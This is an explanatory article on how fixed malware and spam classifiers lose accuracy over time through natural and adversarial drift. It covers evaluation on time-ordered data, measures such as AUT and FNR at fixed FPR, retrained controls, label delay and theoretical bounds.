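# How fixed classifiers lose accuracy over time against adversaries, and the evidence for it

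## Fixed classifiers, adversaries and drift

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In computer security the categories are usually malicious and harmless, and the inputs may be apps, e-mails, card payments, network connections or chatbot prompts. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from examples. Engineers collect inputs whose category they already know, and a training procedure finds a rule that fits them. A fixed classifier keeps the same parameters, input features and alarm threshold after training. But the inputs keep changing, and some of the people who produce them earn money by getting past the classifier. Over time a fixed classifier tends to miss more of what its makers wanted it to catch, which security researchers call time decay.

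### From a program to a verdict

A detector for malware (malicious software), for example, first turns a program into a list of numbers called features. Drebin, a well-known detector for Android apps, uses features that are either one or zero, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or calls a certain operating system function. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, rebuilt Drebin for a collection of 259,230 apps and counted more than two million features, but the detector performed about as well with only the 10,000 most important.

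The detector then combines the features into a score. Drebin's score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each xᵢ is a feature and each wᵢ is its weight. Training sets the weights so that a feature common in malware and rare elsewhere raises the score. Other detectors output an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the program is malware. Finally, the detector flags a program x when its score f(x) exceeds a decision threshold τ (notation from Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026, *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*).

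With a lower threshold τ, a classifier catches more malware but also blocks more harmless programs. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a working detector of malicious web domains with a similar tradeoff. The detector catches 95.6% of malicious domains when it is set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones, and 86.9% when it is set to wrongly flag 0.1%.

### Why a detector may stay unchanged for months

Retraining requires newly labelled examples, and the labels arrive late. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, put this delay at 10 days to more than two years for malware. They cite a 30-day study in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections. In their own simulation on Android apps, a detector that continually updated itself and checked for drift lost half its precision when the true labels arrived one day late.

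Labels also cost money, because an expert has to analyze doubtful files. Minnei and colleagues could cut this work by up to 90% with little loss of detection by having experts label only the most informative files and using the detector's own confident verdicts as labels for some of the rest. Updating a detector can also take a lot of computing. Kan and colleagues estimated that extracting Drebin's features from all of AndroZoo, an archive of more than 22 million apps, would take their three servers almost three years. A new version then needs testing, because it can make mistakes that the old one did not. Ceschin and colleagues point out that nobody would want a detector that blocks Microsoft Word, however much malware it catches.

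Operators can still retrain their classifiers. *MANTIS* describes retraining every day, which its budget allows, and recommends retraining at least every two weeks where daily retraining isn't possible. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies: never retraining, retraining on a schedule, and retraining only when a monitor detects a change in the data. How long a classifier stays fixed depends largely on budget, so it matters how much an operator loses by waiting.

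### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 programs in a month and 100 of them are malicious, which is close to the share Kan and colleagues use for Android apps.

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless programs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious programs that the detector misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share it catches, 80%, and always equals 1 − FNR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless programs that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are malicious, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.71.

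Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5%, which is only 3.5 percentage points above the 90% that a detector would reach by flagging nothing.

F1 depends on the share of malware in the test data, so it can change even when the detector does not. If the same detector, with the same FNR and FPR, is given a month with 900 malicious programs and 100 harmless ones, it catches 720 and raises 5 false alarms. Its precision rises to 99% and its F1 to 0.89, although it is no better at detecting malware or avoiding false alarms. Kan and colleagues found the same effect with real apps when they raised the share of malware in the test data from 10% to 90%, and F1 for one version of Drebin rose from 0.39 to 0.80. F1 can therefore fall just because malware has become rarer. The FNR does not have this problem, but it means little without the FPR, since a detector that flags everything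 has an FNR of zero.

### Three forms of drift

Drift is any change over time in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of a program's features X and its label Y. Three kinds of drift matter here, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the formal definitions.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X), the probability that a program with given features is malicious, stays the same. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a study of malware classification under drift, gives the example of calls to operating-system functions that become more or less frequent over the years. Such a shift may not harm a fixed classifier, but it does when programs move into a region where the training data had few examples and the learned rule was mostly guesswork.

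In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the class proportions, P(Y), change while the make-up of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. The increase from 100 malicious programs to 900 is a pure case, in which FNR and FPR stay the same but precision and F1 change greatly. The change in P(Y) can also change P(Y|X). For example, an alarm from the example detector is right 64% of the time in the first month and 99% in the second.

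Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. Suppose nearly every app in the training data that reads incoming text messages and draws over other apps' windows was a harmless messenger. Then a new malware family (a group of malicious programs with shared code) uses the same two abilities to steal bank passwords. A fixed classifier will still label these programs harmless, even if the overall mix of features and the share of malware have not changed.

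Security researchers commonly use "concept drift" loosely for all three forms, and both *Transcending Transcend* and *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on updating malware detectors, do so openly. An older distinction separates "real" drift, in which the concept itself changes, from "virtual" drift, in which only the data change. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, class malware drift as virtual, while *ADAPT* classes it as mainly real. They probably disagree because they define the input differently. A program that steals passwords is malicious in any year, so the concept has hardly changed if the input is the whole program. But if the input is a short list of features, the same list can describe a messaging app one year and a password stealer the next.

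Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Ceschin and colleagues distinguish four patterns: a new attack appears suddenly, new attacks gradually replace old ones, small modifications add up over a long period, or an attack that had disappeared returns. An average over several years can hide which of these happened.

### Natural and adversarial drift

Natural drift is change that would happen even if nobody were trying to avoid detection. Harmless software changes all the time, and a detector trained before a new programming interface existed may start to flag the apps that use it. Malware also changes for ordinary reasons. Singh and colleagues describe malware authors who add features, fix bugs and move to new compilers, as any programmer does. They distinguish this from polymorphic evolution, in which an automated tool encrypts or scrambles a program so that each copy looks different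 but does the same thing. Polymorphic evolution is adversarial drift because its purpose is to escape detection. Many cases are less clear, because a rewrite that adds a feature may also happen to evade a scanner, and the file contains no record of the author's motives.

Adversarial drift has a narrow and a broad sense, and much depends on which one a study can observe.

In the narrow sense, the drift is a response to the deployed classifier itself. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) laid the groundwork, noting that designers of learning systems often assume stationarity, meaning that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. An adversary has good reason to break that assumption. The paper divides attacks into causative ones, which tamper with the training data, and exploratory ones, which probe the trained classifier to learn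 what it lets through. Once training is over, a fixed classifier faces only exploratory attacks. If it answers each probe with something like "request denied", the adversary can map the space of acceptable inputs, and one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. That knowledge stays valid because a fixed classifier keeps giving the same answers. Regular retraining removes this advantage, but it gives the adversary a new chance to plant misleading examples.

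Barreno and colleagues mention drift only in passing, as a side effect that might give an attack away. Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) made adversarial drift their main subject in *Approaches to adversarial drift*. Baqazi's slides on that paper, which have the same title, define it as changes designed to evade the classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) give the strictest definition in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. They require that only the malicious class changes, that the change depends on the deployed classifier because the adversary has studied it first, and that the change makes that classifier perform worse. For example, a malware author discovers that a certain permission carries a large weight in Drebin and rewrites the malware to do without it, so the score drops below τ. If the operator had deployed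 a model with different weights, the author would have changed something else.

The broad sense covers everything people do to evade defences in general. According to *Transcending Transcend*, the profit motive drives malware authors to try to escape app-store owners, antivirus companies and users. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, cites evidence that developers often submit early versions of their malware to public detection tools. An author who does this may be adapting to dozens of commercial products at once and to no single classifier in particular. (A few writers use the term for something else again: in *Learn to Adapt* (2022) an adversarial drift consists of samples that someone injects to fool the monitor that watches for drift.)

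Most archives can show adversarial drift only in the broad sense. Kan and colleagues, for example, trained their version of Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 to 2018. Nobody writing malware in 2016 could have probed that model, because it did not exist yet. If it missed more malware in 2016 than in 2015, malware authors may have contributed by evading the antivirus products of the day, some of which may have used similar features. The decline measured on such an archive therefore includes any natural drift in those years, but excludes any further loss of accuracy once people start working against that specific classifier. Observing adversarial drift in the narrow sense requires records from a system that adversaries actually faced.

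### Time decay is different from a crafted evasion

Much of the research on attacks against machine learning examines whether someone can alter one input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Ceschin and colleagues describe a test in which researchers hid malware inside an outer program and padded it with data from harmless software. A model that had classified the original files as malware with 91.69% confidence on average now classified the disguised files as harmless with 93.28%. The attack would work just as well on a classifier one day old, so the experiment doesn't show how accuracy changes over time.

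A classifier's loss of accuracy over time is averaged over all the samples it receives, so one that is easy to evade may stay accurate for years if nobody tries. A classifier that resists every known evasion technique may still lose accuracy because ordinary software has changed. Evasion adds to the measured decay when a technique spreads and makes up a noticeable share of the traffic. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) is designed to separate vulnerability to evasion from decay over time. It tests crafted evasions on more than a decade of Android apps, against classifiers trained on the same year's data, on an earlier year's data without updates, and on all the data up to that point.

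Studies of time decay need to establish whether accuracy falls, how fast, and who causes it. Checking for a fall requires test data in date order, divided into periods such as months (time slots). A single figure such as the Area Under Time can summarise the results. The reported speed of decay varies enormously. The *MANTIS* team noticed a loss of precision after 14 days. Singh and colleagues followed three malware families for more than five years and, after removing the scrambled outer layer, found so little drift in the code that retraining barely changed accuracy, though they warn against generalising from so few families. Who causes a fall is the hardest to establish, because a rising FNR looks much the same whether malware authors were evading the detector being tested, evading another one, or just updating their software.

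## Measuring decline on time-ordered data

Researchers usually measure time decay with an archive replay, which uses stored data to estimate how a detector would have performed if nobody had updated it. This requires a collection in which every item has a date and a label. Kan and colleagues sort the items by date, train a classifier on the earliest ones, and freeze its parameters, features and threshold. They divide the later items into time slots of equal length, run the frozen classifier on each slot, and compare its predictions with the labels. Their replay of Drebin had 48 monthly test slots. They prefer a test period longer than the training period because they want to estimate long-term performance.

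A slot has to be short enough to show when accuracy fell, but it also has to contain enough items for a reliable estimate. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, calculate that 1,000 independent test items are enough to estimate an error rate to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 10,000 to within 1 point. If a month has 1,000 apps and 10% are malicious, its FNR is calculated from only 100 apps, and by the same formula it could be off by as much as 10 points. A rise from 20% to 25% between neighbouring months may therefore be chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a detector that misses one member of a malware family tends to miss other members too.

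Testing at wide intervals saves work, but *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) warns that periodic tests give only snapshots, which may not represent the time just before or after, and can miss short-lived changes. For example, a three-week attack campaign could start and end between two quarterly tests.

### Three constraints on the data

Kan and colleagues impose three constraints on the data, and *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) still treats them as conditions of a valid test.

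Every training item must be older than every test item. Many studies have instead used cross-validation, which shuffles the collection, splits it into, say, ten parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. Shuffling puts at least one member of almost every malware family into the training data, but in real use new families appear after training. Kan and colleagues found that Drebin reached an F1 of 0.85 under cross-validation but 0.47 when all the training data was older than the test data.

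Feature selection can also leak information from the future. Kan and colleagues selected their 10,000 features using only the apps from 2014, and they insist that experimenters treat the test labels as unknown when tuning a detector. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) built its feature list for about a million Android apps by pooling features across 2013 to 2025. A classifier trained on its 2013 and 2014 apps therefore uses a feature list drawn partly from later years, even though its weights are learned only from the earlier apps.

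In each slot, malicious and harmless items must come from the same period. If the harmless apps in a test date from 2016 and the malware from 2013, a classifier can score well by checking for a programming interface introduced in 2015, which indicates an app's age but not whether it is malicious. Mismatched periods can raise or lower a detector's score. In the 2019 paper that Kan and colleagues later extended, the mismatch raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. On the larger collection in the extended version, the mismatch lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30.

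The share of malicious items in the test data must match the share in real use. A higher share would inflate F1. Kan and colleagues gathered estimates for Android apps ranging from about 6% to 16%, settled on 10%, and let individual months vary between 8% and 12%. The right share depends on the field. Most Android apps are harmless, while most web addresses in records of software downloads are malicious. The constraint applies only to test data. Experimenters can train on whatever share works best, because choosing it is part of designing the detector.

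### Running totals and test-then-train

An experimenter can compute each slot's score from that slot's items alone (a point estimate) or from all the test items up to that date (a cumulative estimate). Suppose a detector sees the same number of malicious items every month, and its monthly FNR is 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and then 50%. Its cumulative FNR is 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and then 30%, which by the fifth month understates the detector's miss rate on new malware by 20 percentage points.

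Kan and colleagues therefore report point estimates. They think cumulative estimates can help show a smoothed trend but are misleading on their own when some time slots hold few items. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) adds that running figures for precision, recall and false positives become hard to interpret over a long stream whose make-up changes.

Research on data streams often does without a fixed split. In test-then-train or prequential evaluation, the model first predicts the label of the next item. The experimenter records whether the prediction was right, and the model then learns from the item before moving on. Gama and colleagues define the prequential error after i items as the average of all losses so far:

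P_e(i) = (1/i) · Σ from k=1 to i of e_k

Here e_k is 1 if the model got item k wrong and 0 otherwise. This is a running total, so it lags in the same way as the cumulative FNR. Early mistakes, made when the model had seen few examples, also affect it for a long time. Gama and colleagues recommend reducing the influence of old errors, either by averaging over only the most recent items or by shrinking the weight of each error a little at every step.

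In an experiment on artificial streams with one sudden change in the data, a standard statistical alarm monitored the error. The alarm missed the change in seven of eight combinations of stream and learning method when it monitored the plain running error. It detected the change in nearly every run when the error was calculated with fading or a sliding window.

Even with fading, prequential evaluation can't measure how a fixed classifier's accuracy changes over time, because the model changes after every item. A flat error curve may mean that the data stayed the same, or that they changed a lot and the model adapted. The method suits detectors that operators update continually.

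### What the Area Under Time measures

Kan and colleagues summarise a series of point estimates with the Area Under Time:

AUT(P, N) = 1/(N−1) · Σ from k=1 to N−1 of [P(X_k) + P(X_{k+1})]/2

P is any performance measure, such as F1 or recall, P(X_k) is its value in slot k, and N is the number of slots. The formula averages the values for each pair of neighbouring slots, then averages the results. This gives the area under the performance curve, scaled so that a perfect score in every slot gives an AUT of 1.

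The table compares three imaginary detectors over five months.

| Detector | F1 in months 1 to 5 | AUT | Change in F1 per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.10 |

For detector A, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, so its AUT is their average, 0.70. Detector B has the same AUT without declining, and detector C has it while improving. AUT measures average performance over the test period, although papers often present it as a measure of robustness to time decay. A detector that starts high and falls quickly can therefore have a higher AUT than one that starts lower and never changes.

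AUT also depends on where the test period ends. In the replay by Kan and colleagues, Drebin's AUT for F1 was 0.61 over the first 24 months and 0.50 over all 48, so AUTs from test periods of different lengths aren't comparable. The first and last slots count half as much as the others, which matters when there are few slots. If F1 is 0.9 in the first month and 0.5 in each of the next four, the plain average is 0.58 but the AUT is 0.55.

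A single AUT can also hide changes in which classifier performs better. Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same input features, had almost equal AUTs over 48 months (0.50 and 0.49), but DeepDrebin was ahead in the second year and behind in the third. Kan and colleagues now suggest also computing AUT over shorter windows. Drebin's AUT over three-month windows fell from 0.75 at the start to 0.14 at the end.

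### Measures of rate

The simplest measure of how fast a detector declines is the slope of a line through its monthly scores. A single bad month can change the slope of an ordinary least-squares line substantially. If detector A's last score were 0.1 instead of 0.5, its least-squares slope would go from −0.10 to −0.18 per month. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months, which would stay at −0.10 in this example.

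A single slope doesn't show the shape of the decline, since a sudden drop and a gradual one can produce the same slope. A slope fitted to half a year of data may also partly reflect the time of year. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports seasonal patterns in the monthly errors of language models.

Operators may care more about how long a detector stays usable. They can set a limit, such as an FNR of 30% at an FPR of 1%, and count the slots until the detector first exceeds it. When slots are small, requiring two consecutive slots over the limit is safer. If the detector never exceeds the limit before the archive ends, the count is only a lower bound on its useful life.

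Both measures follow one model from one starting date, and that date may be unusual. A grid of training periods against test periods avoids relying on a single start. The grid below uses invented numbers to show FNRs at an FPR of 1%. When training and testing fall in the same year, the test uses items held back from training.

| Training data up to | Tested on year 1 | Tested on year 2 | Tested on year 3 |
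|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Year 2 | – | 12% | 27% |
| Year 3 | – | – | 25% |

Researchers summarise such grids in different ways. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares the average of the same-year cells (15.7% here) with the average of all cells in which the test year comes after the training data (27.3%). The difference, 11.7 points, is its measure of decay. This measure mixes short and long gaps. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022), a study of text classifiers, instead takes a separate average for each gap length. In the example, models lose 12.5 points on average after one year and 25 after two.

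These calculations compare cells along a row, where the model stays the same and the test data change. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) compares cells down a column, where models trained on data from different years are tested on the same data. It fits a line to each column and averages the slopes. In this example, that gives 6.5 points per year, about half the rate along the rows, because year 3 is harder for every model. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* adjusts for such differences in difficulty by expressing each score relative to the average of all models on the same test year.

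Testing models trained on data from different periods on a single test period can show that newer training data help on that period, but not that performance falls over time. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) criticises earlier studies for using this design. It recommends training models on several periods and testing each on all the later ones.

Some studies group the test data into near and far periods. Haque and colleagues trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested on held-out apps from the same two years, a near period (2016 and 2017), and a far period (2018 to 2025). Grouping makes the results easy to read but can hide changes within a period. Average F1 was lower in the far period than in the near one for all four classifiers, but the yearly curves show F1 recovering between 2019 and 2022 before dropping again.

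### When F1 falls but the detector has not aged

Because F1 depends on the share of malicious items, a drop in that share can look like decay. A detector with a constant recall of 90% and a constant FPR of 1% has an F1 of about 0.90 when 10% of items are malicious. If the share falls to 2%, precision drops from 91% to 65% and F1 drops to 0.75.

This complicates the results of Haque and colleagues. They aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, a balance not found in real use, but could not find enough malware for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025. F1 fell most sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, and the scarcity of malware may have exaggerated both drops. It can't explain all of the decline, because the FNR also rose steeply.

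It is better to report the FNR together with the FPR in every slot, which an experimenter can do in two ways. The first is to keep the threshold set after training and report both error rates, which are the rates the detector's users would have experienced. The second is to reset the threshold in each slot so that the FPR is fixed, for example at 1%, and then report the FNR. Resetting makes slots and detectors comparable, but it uses the labels of the test data, so no operator could have done it at the time. A paper should state which method it uses, because the two give different results for a detector whose threshold has gone stale.

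### Stale thresholds and lost rankings

A threshold becomes outdated when scores shift. Suppose three malicious apps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the first year and three harmless ones score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. A year later, new malicious apps score 0.48, 0.47 and 0.45, and harmless ones score the same as before. The detector now misses all the malware, but lowering the threshold to 0.42 would catch all of it without flagging any harmless apps. If the new malicious apps had instead scored 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, no threshold would separate the classes, and the operator would have to retrain the detector or give it new features.

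ROC-AUC helps to tell these cases apart. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores, and it doesn't depend on the threshold or on the share of malicious items. If F1 falls while ROC-AUC holds steady, the likely causes are a stale threshold or a change in class proportions. If both fall, the detector has become worse at ranking malicious items above harmless ones.

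Haque and colleagues report both F1 and ROC-AUC for API Graph, an older collection of Android apps. They trained LightGBM, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on apps from 2012. Its F1 fell from 0.86 on apps from 2013 to an average of 0.68 on apps from 2015 to 2018, while its ROC-AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. The FNR rose from 22% to 45%, and the FPR rose from 0.33% to 0.61%. A stale threshold alone can't explain both increases, because moving a threshold along an unchanged ranking lowers one error rate whenever it raises the other. The ranking must therefore have become worse among the high-scoring apps near the threshold. ROC-AUC fell only slightly because it gives as much weight to FPRs of 20% or 50%, at which nobody would run a detector, as to those below 1%.

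The same classifier lost much more of its ranking on the LAMDA collection:

| Test period | F1 | ROC-AUC | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same years as training | 0.97 | 0.996 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Near (2016–2017) | 0.59 | 0.74 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| Far (2018–2025) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The ranking had already deteriorated by the near period. Between the near and far periods, the FNR rose again, but the FPR fell and ROC-AUC didn't get worse. That pattern fits a threshold that had become too strict for the newer apps. The evidence for this second change is weak, though, because results varied greatly from year to year within each period.

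### The retrained control

A fixed model's false negative rate can rise because its training data have aged or because the newer test items are harder for any model. Experimenters can separate these causes with a retrained control, which is a model of the same kind that they update before each time slot and test on the same items as the fixed model.

In the grid above, for example, the fixed model and the control are identical in year 2 because both were trained on year 1, and both miss 20% of malicious items. Before year 3, the experimenter retrains the control on data up to the end of year 2. In year 3 the control misses 27% and the fixed model misses 35%. The fixed model's FNR has risen by 15 points, 8 of which newer training data would have prevented. The other 7 appear even with retraining. Without the control, the experimenter could mistakenly attribute all 15 points to ageing.

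For a fair comparison, the two models must differ only in the age of their data. A control that learns from everything up to each slot also has more data than the fixed model, which may explain part of its advantage. Training windows of equal size avoid this. Both models also need the same FPR, since otherwise one may catch more malware just by raising more alarms. If the control learns from labels that didn't exist on the date of the simulated update, the gap between the models overstates what an operator could have gained by updating.

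Controls can also decline considerably. Herzog and colleagues updated ten Android malware detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps. On Hypercube, a collection of apps from 2021 to 2024, all ten lost between 0.81 and 1.61 percentage points of F1 per month. Under similar monthly updates, F1 mostly stayed level or rose on two older collections and changed only slightly on a third. A fixed detector would probably have declined on Hypercube too, but not all of its decline could be attributed to a lack of updates. The updated detectors may have declined because the newer malware was harder to recognise from the available features, or because 400 labels a month were too few when between 1,700 and 5,600 apps arrived.

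### Late and revised labels

All these measures depend on correct labels. Labels for Android apps usually come from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus products. Kan and colleagues count an app as malicious if at least four products flag it and as harmless if none does. They leave out the apps in between, which make up about 9% of the AndroZoo archive. Those are likely to be the hardest cases, so leaving them out probably makes every detector look better than it would in use.

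Antivirus verdicts also change. The 2019 paper that Kan and colleagues built on cites evidence that they settle after about a year, and its replay ended in December 2016 partly for that reason. If an experimenter collects the labels too early, some recent malware is still labelled harmless. A detector that flags this malware is scored as wrong, and one that misses it is scored as right. The malware already labelled correctly is mostly the kind that antivirus products recognise easily. The final slots of a replay can therefore show too high an FPR and too low an FNR, which could hide real decay. Experimenters can check for this by collecting the labels again later and recalculating the scores.

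In a live system, label delay affects how the test is designed. Prequential evaluation usually assumes that labels arrive immediately or after a fixed number of items. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, describes an alternative for long, variable delays. The operator stores items until their labels arrive, then uses each batch for testing before using it for training. Scoring whole batches also lets the operator calculate ROC-AUC.

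*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes a further refinement, in which the experimenter scores a model's prediction for an item when it arrives, again at intervals, and once more when the label becomes known. A fixed classifier makes the same prediction each time. An updated model may correct a wrong prediction, but too late for a user who installed the app on the first day. A fair comparison between the two should use the predictions made on arrival.

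Often only some items get labels. Gama and colleagues note that experimenters can still calculate the prequential error from the labelled items, but the result depends on how the operator chose them. If analysts check only the items that the detector flags, they don't find the malware it misses, so the FNR is unknown. If they check the items about which the detector is least certain, the sample contains too many difficult cases. For this reason, Herzog and colleagues do not set their thresholds from such labels. Labelling a small random sample would avoid the problem, but where malware is rare, most of the labelling effort would go into harmless items.

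### Whether a model's own confidence gives warning

Until labels arrive, an operator has little evidence of a detector's accuracy except the detector's own confidence. If a detector became less certain whenever it was about to make mistakes, its confidence could warn of decline before labels arrived. Herzog and colleagues built a framework called AURORA to test whether this happens. In their main experiment, they trained ten detectors on 67,953 Android apps from 2021. Each month from January 2022, every detector classified that month's apps and then trained on 400 of them that it had been unsure about. They report results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Some detectors had more than one way of calculating confidence, so there were 16 confidence measures in all.

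AURORA's ranking test works like ROC-AUC, but for mistakes instead of malware. It gives the probability that an app the detector got wrong had a higher uncertainty score than an app it got right. A value of 0.5 means that the uncertainty scores contain no information about mistakes. Over the first six months, the 16 uncertainty measures averaged between 0.54 and 0.74. Thirteen of them trended downward. In the worst case, a measure for the HCC detector fell from 0.62 to 0.48, which is no better than chance.

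The measures were also of limited use for finding individual mistakes. Checking the 400 most doubtful apps each month would have found between 17% and 31% of the detector's errors, depending on the measure, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random.

An operator might instead track how many apps a detector is uncertain about and treat a rise as a warning. Each month, Herzog and colleagues set an uncertainty threshold that would have referred 400 apps a month to analysts over the preceding six months. Referrals should have exceeded this target if uncertainty had grown as accuracy fell, but for 13 of the 16 measures they averaged below it. This was partly because the number of new apps was shrinking, and a threshold based on busier months refers fewer of them. Referrals exceeded the target by a growing margin for only one measure, the HCC one that ended up no better than chance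 at ranking mistakes.

This study shows that a detector's accuracy and the quality of its confidence can move in opposite directions. On an older collection, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month, while a measure of how well its confidence ranked its mistakes fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Because the detectors were updated monthly, the study doesn't directly show how a fixed classifier's confidence behaves.

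## Theoretical reasons for the decline

A fixed classifier's error rates stay the same, apart from chance variation, if the data don't change. Any decline in accuracy must therefore come from changes in the data, and learning theory can put an upper bound on the decline regardless of what caused the changes. Predicting that a decline will happen requires further assumptions, mainly about what adversaries want and how hard it is for them to get it.

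### Limits that hold for any drift

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. An event can be any set of labelled programs, such as malicious apps that read text messages. If these apps make up 3% of all apps in one month and 5% in the next, the distance between the two months' distributions is at least 0.02.

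Let P_t be the distribution of labelled programs in slot t, and let B be the set of labelled programs that the classifier gets wrong. B stays the same because the classifier does, so the error in slot t is P_t(B). If successive slots are never more than Δ apart, then:

P_t(B) − P_{t−1}(B) ≤ TV(P_t, P_{t−1}) ≤ Δ

P_t(B) ≤ P_0(B) + tΔ

Adding up the first line over t slots gives the second. Since the early 1990s, learning theorists have assumed a maximum drift per step, according to the history in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023).

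The same argument limits the FNR if P_t covers only malicious programs. With a starting FNR of 5% and a Δ of 0.02 per month, the FNR after a year is at most 29%. It could also stay at 5% or fall, because the error can change by up to Δ each month in either direction. If every app switched to a new icon format that the classifier ignores, the total variation distance would be 1 although no verdict had changed. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) obtains tighter limits by replacing total variation with discrepancy, which counts only the differences that can affect the losses of the classifiers under study.

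Retraining does not remove the problem, because training examples are always somewhat old. For a classifier trained on the r most recent examples, Mazzetto and Upfal give an extra error of the order of √(ν/r) + rΔ, where ν measures how flexible the family of classifiers is and Δ is the drift per example. Using more examples reduces the first term, which is the error from random sampling, but increases the second, which is the error from older data. The best choice of r gives a total of the order of (νΔ)^(1/3). This limit stays constant over time, while the limit for a fixed classifier rises with every slot.

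Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare two sets of data directly, without any steps in between. Leaving out an allowance for sample size, their bound for a classifier h is:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ d + λ

The term d is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees on old inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones. Ben-David and colleagues use d instead of total variation because total variation can't be estimated reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. An operator can approximate d from unlabelled data by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it does, the further apart the two periods are. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single classifier in the family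 achieves.

Estimating λ, however, requires labels from the new period. If a password stealer has the same features as a harmless messaging app from last year, d is zero but λ is large, because no classifier can give the same features two different labels. A monitor that checks only unlabelled inputs would not detect this change.

Both bounds are upper limits, so they allow a decline but don't predict one. There is an informal reason to expect some decline even without an adversary. Training selects a rule because it did well on the old data, and part of that success may rest on patterns specific to that period. A random change is then more likely to hurt the rule than to help it, and an adversary makes changes that are meant to hurt it.

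### A spammer who weighs costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter, naive Bayes, adds up a weight for each word, much as Drebin does for each feature. Words common in legitimate mail lower the score. The spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting through. For example, suppose a message scores 6 above the threshold and each added word lowers the score by 0.5 at a cost of 1. The spammer needs 12 words, at a total cost of 12, so they will add them if the gain is 20 but not if it is 10.

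Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They also built an adversary-aware filter, which estimates how likely an innocent-looking message is to be disguised spam.

| What the spammer may do | Ordinary filter: missed spam | Ordinary filter: false alarms | Aware filter: missed spam | Aware filter: false alarms |
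|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. Its false alarms did not change, because a spammer cannot edit other people's legitimate mail. The aware filter performed well, but the conditions favored it, since it was given the spammer's costs and the spammer did not know it existed.

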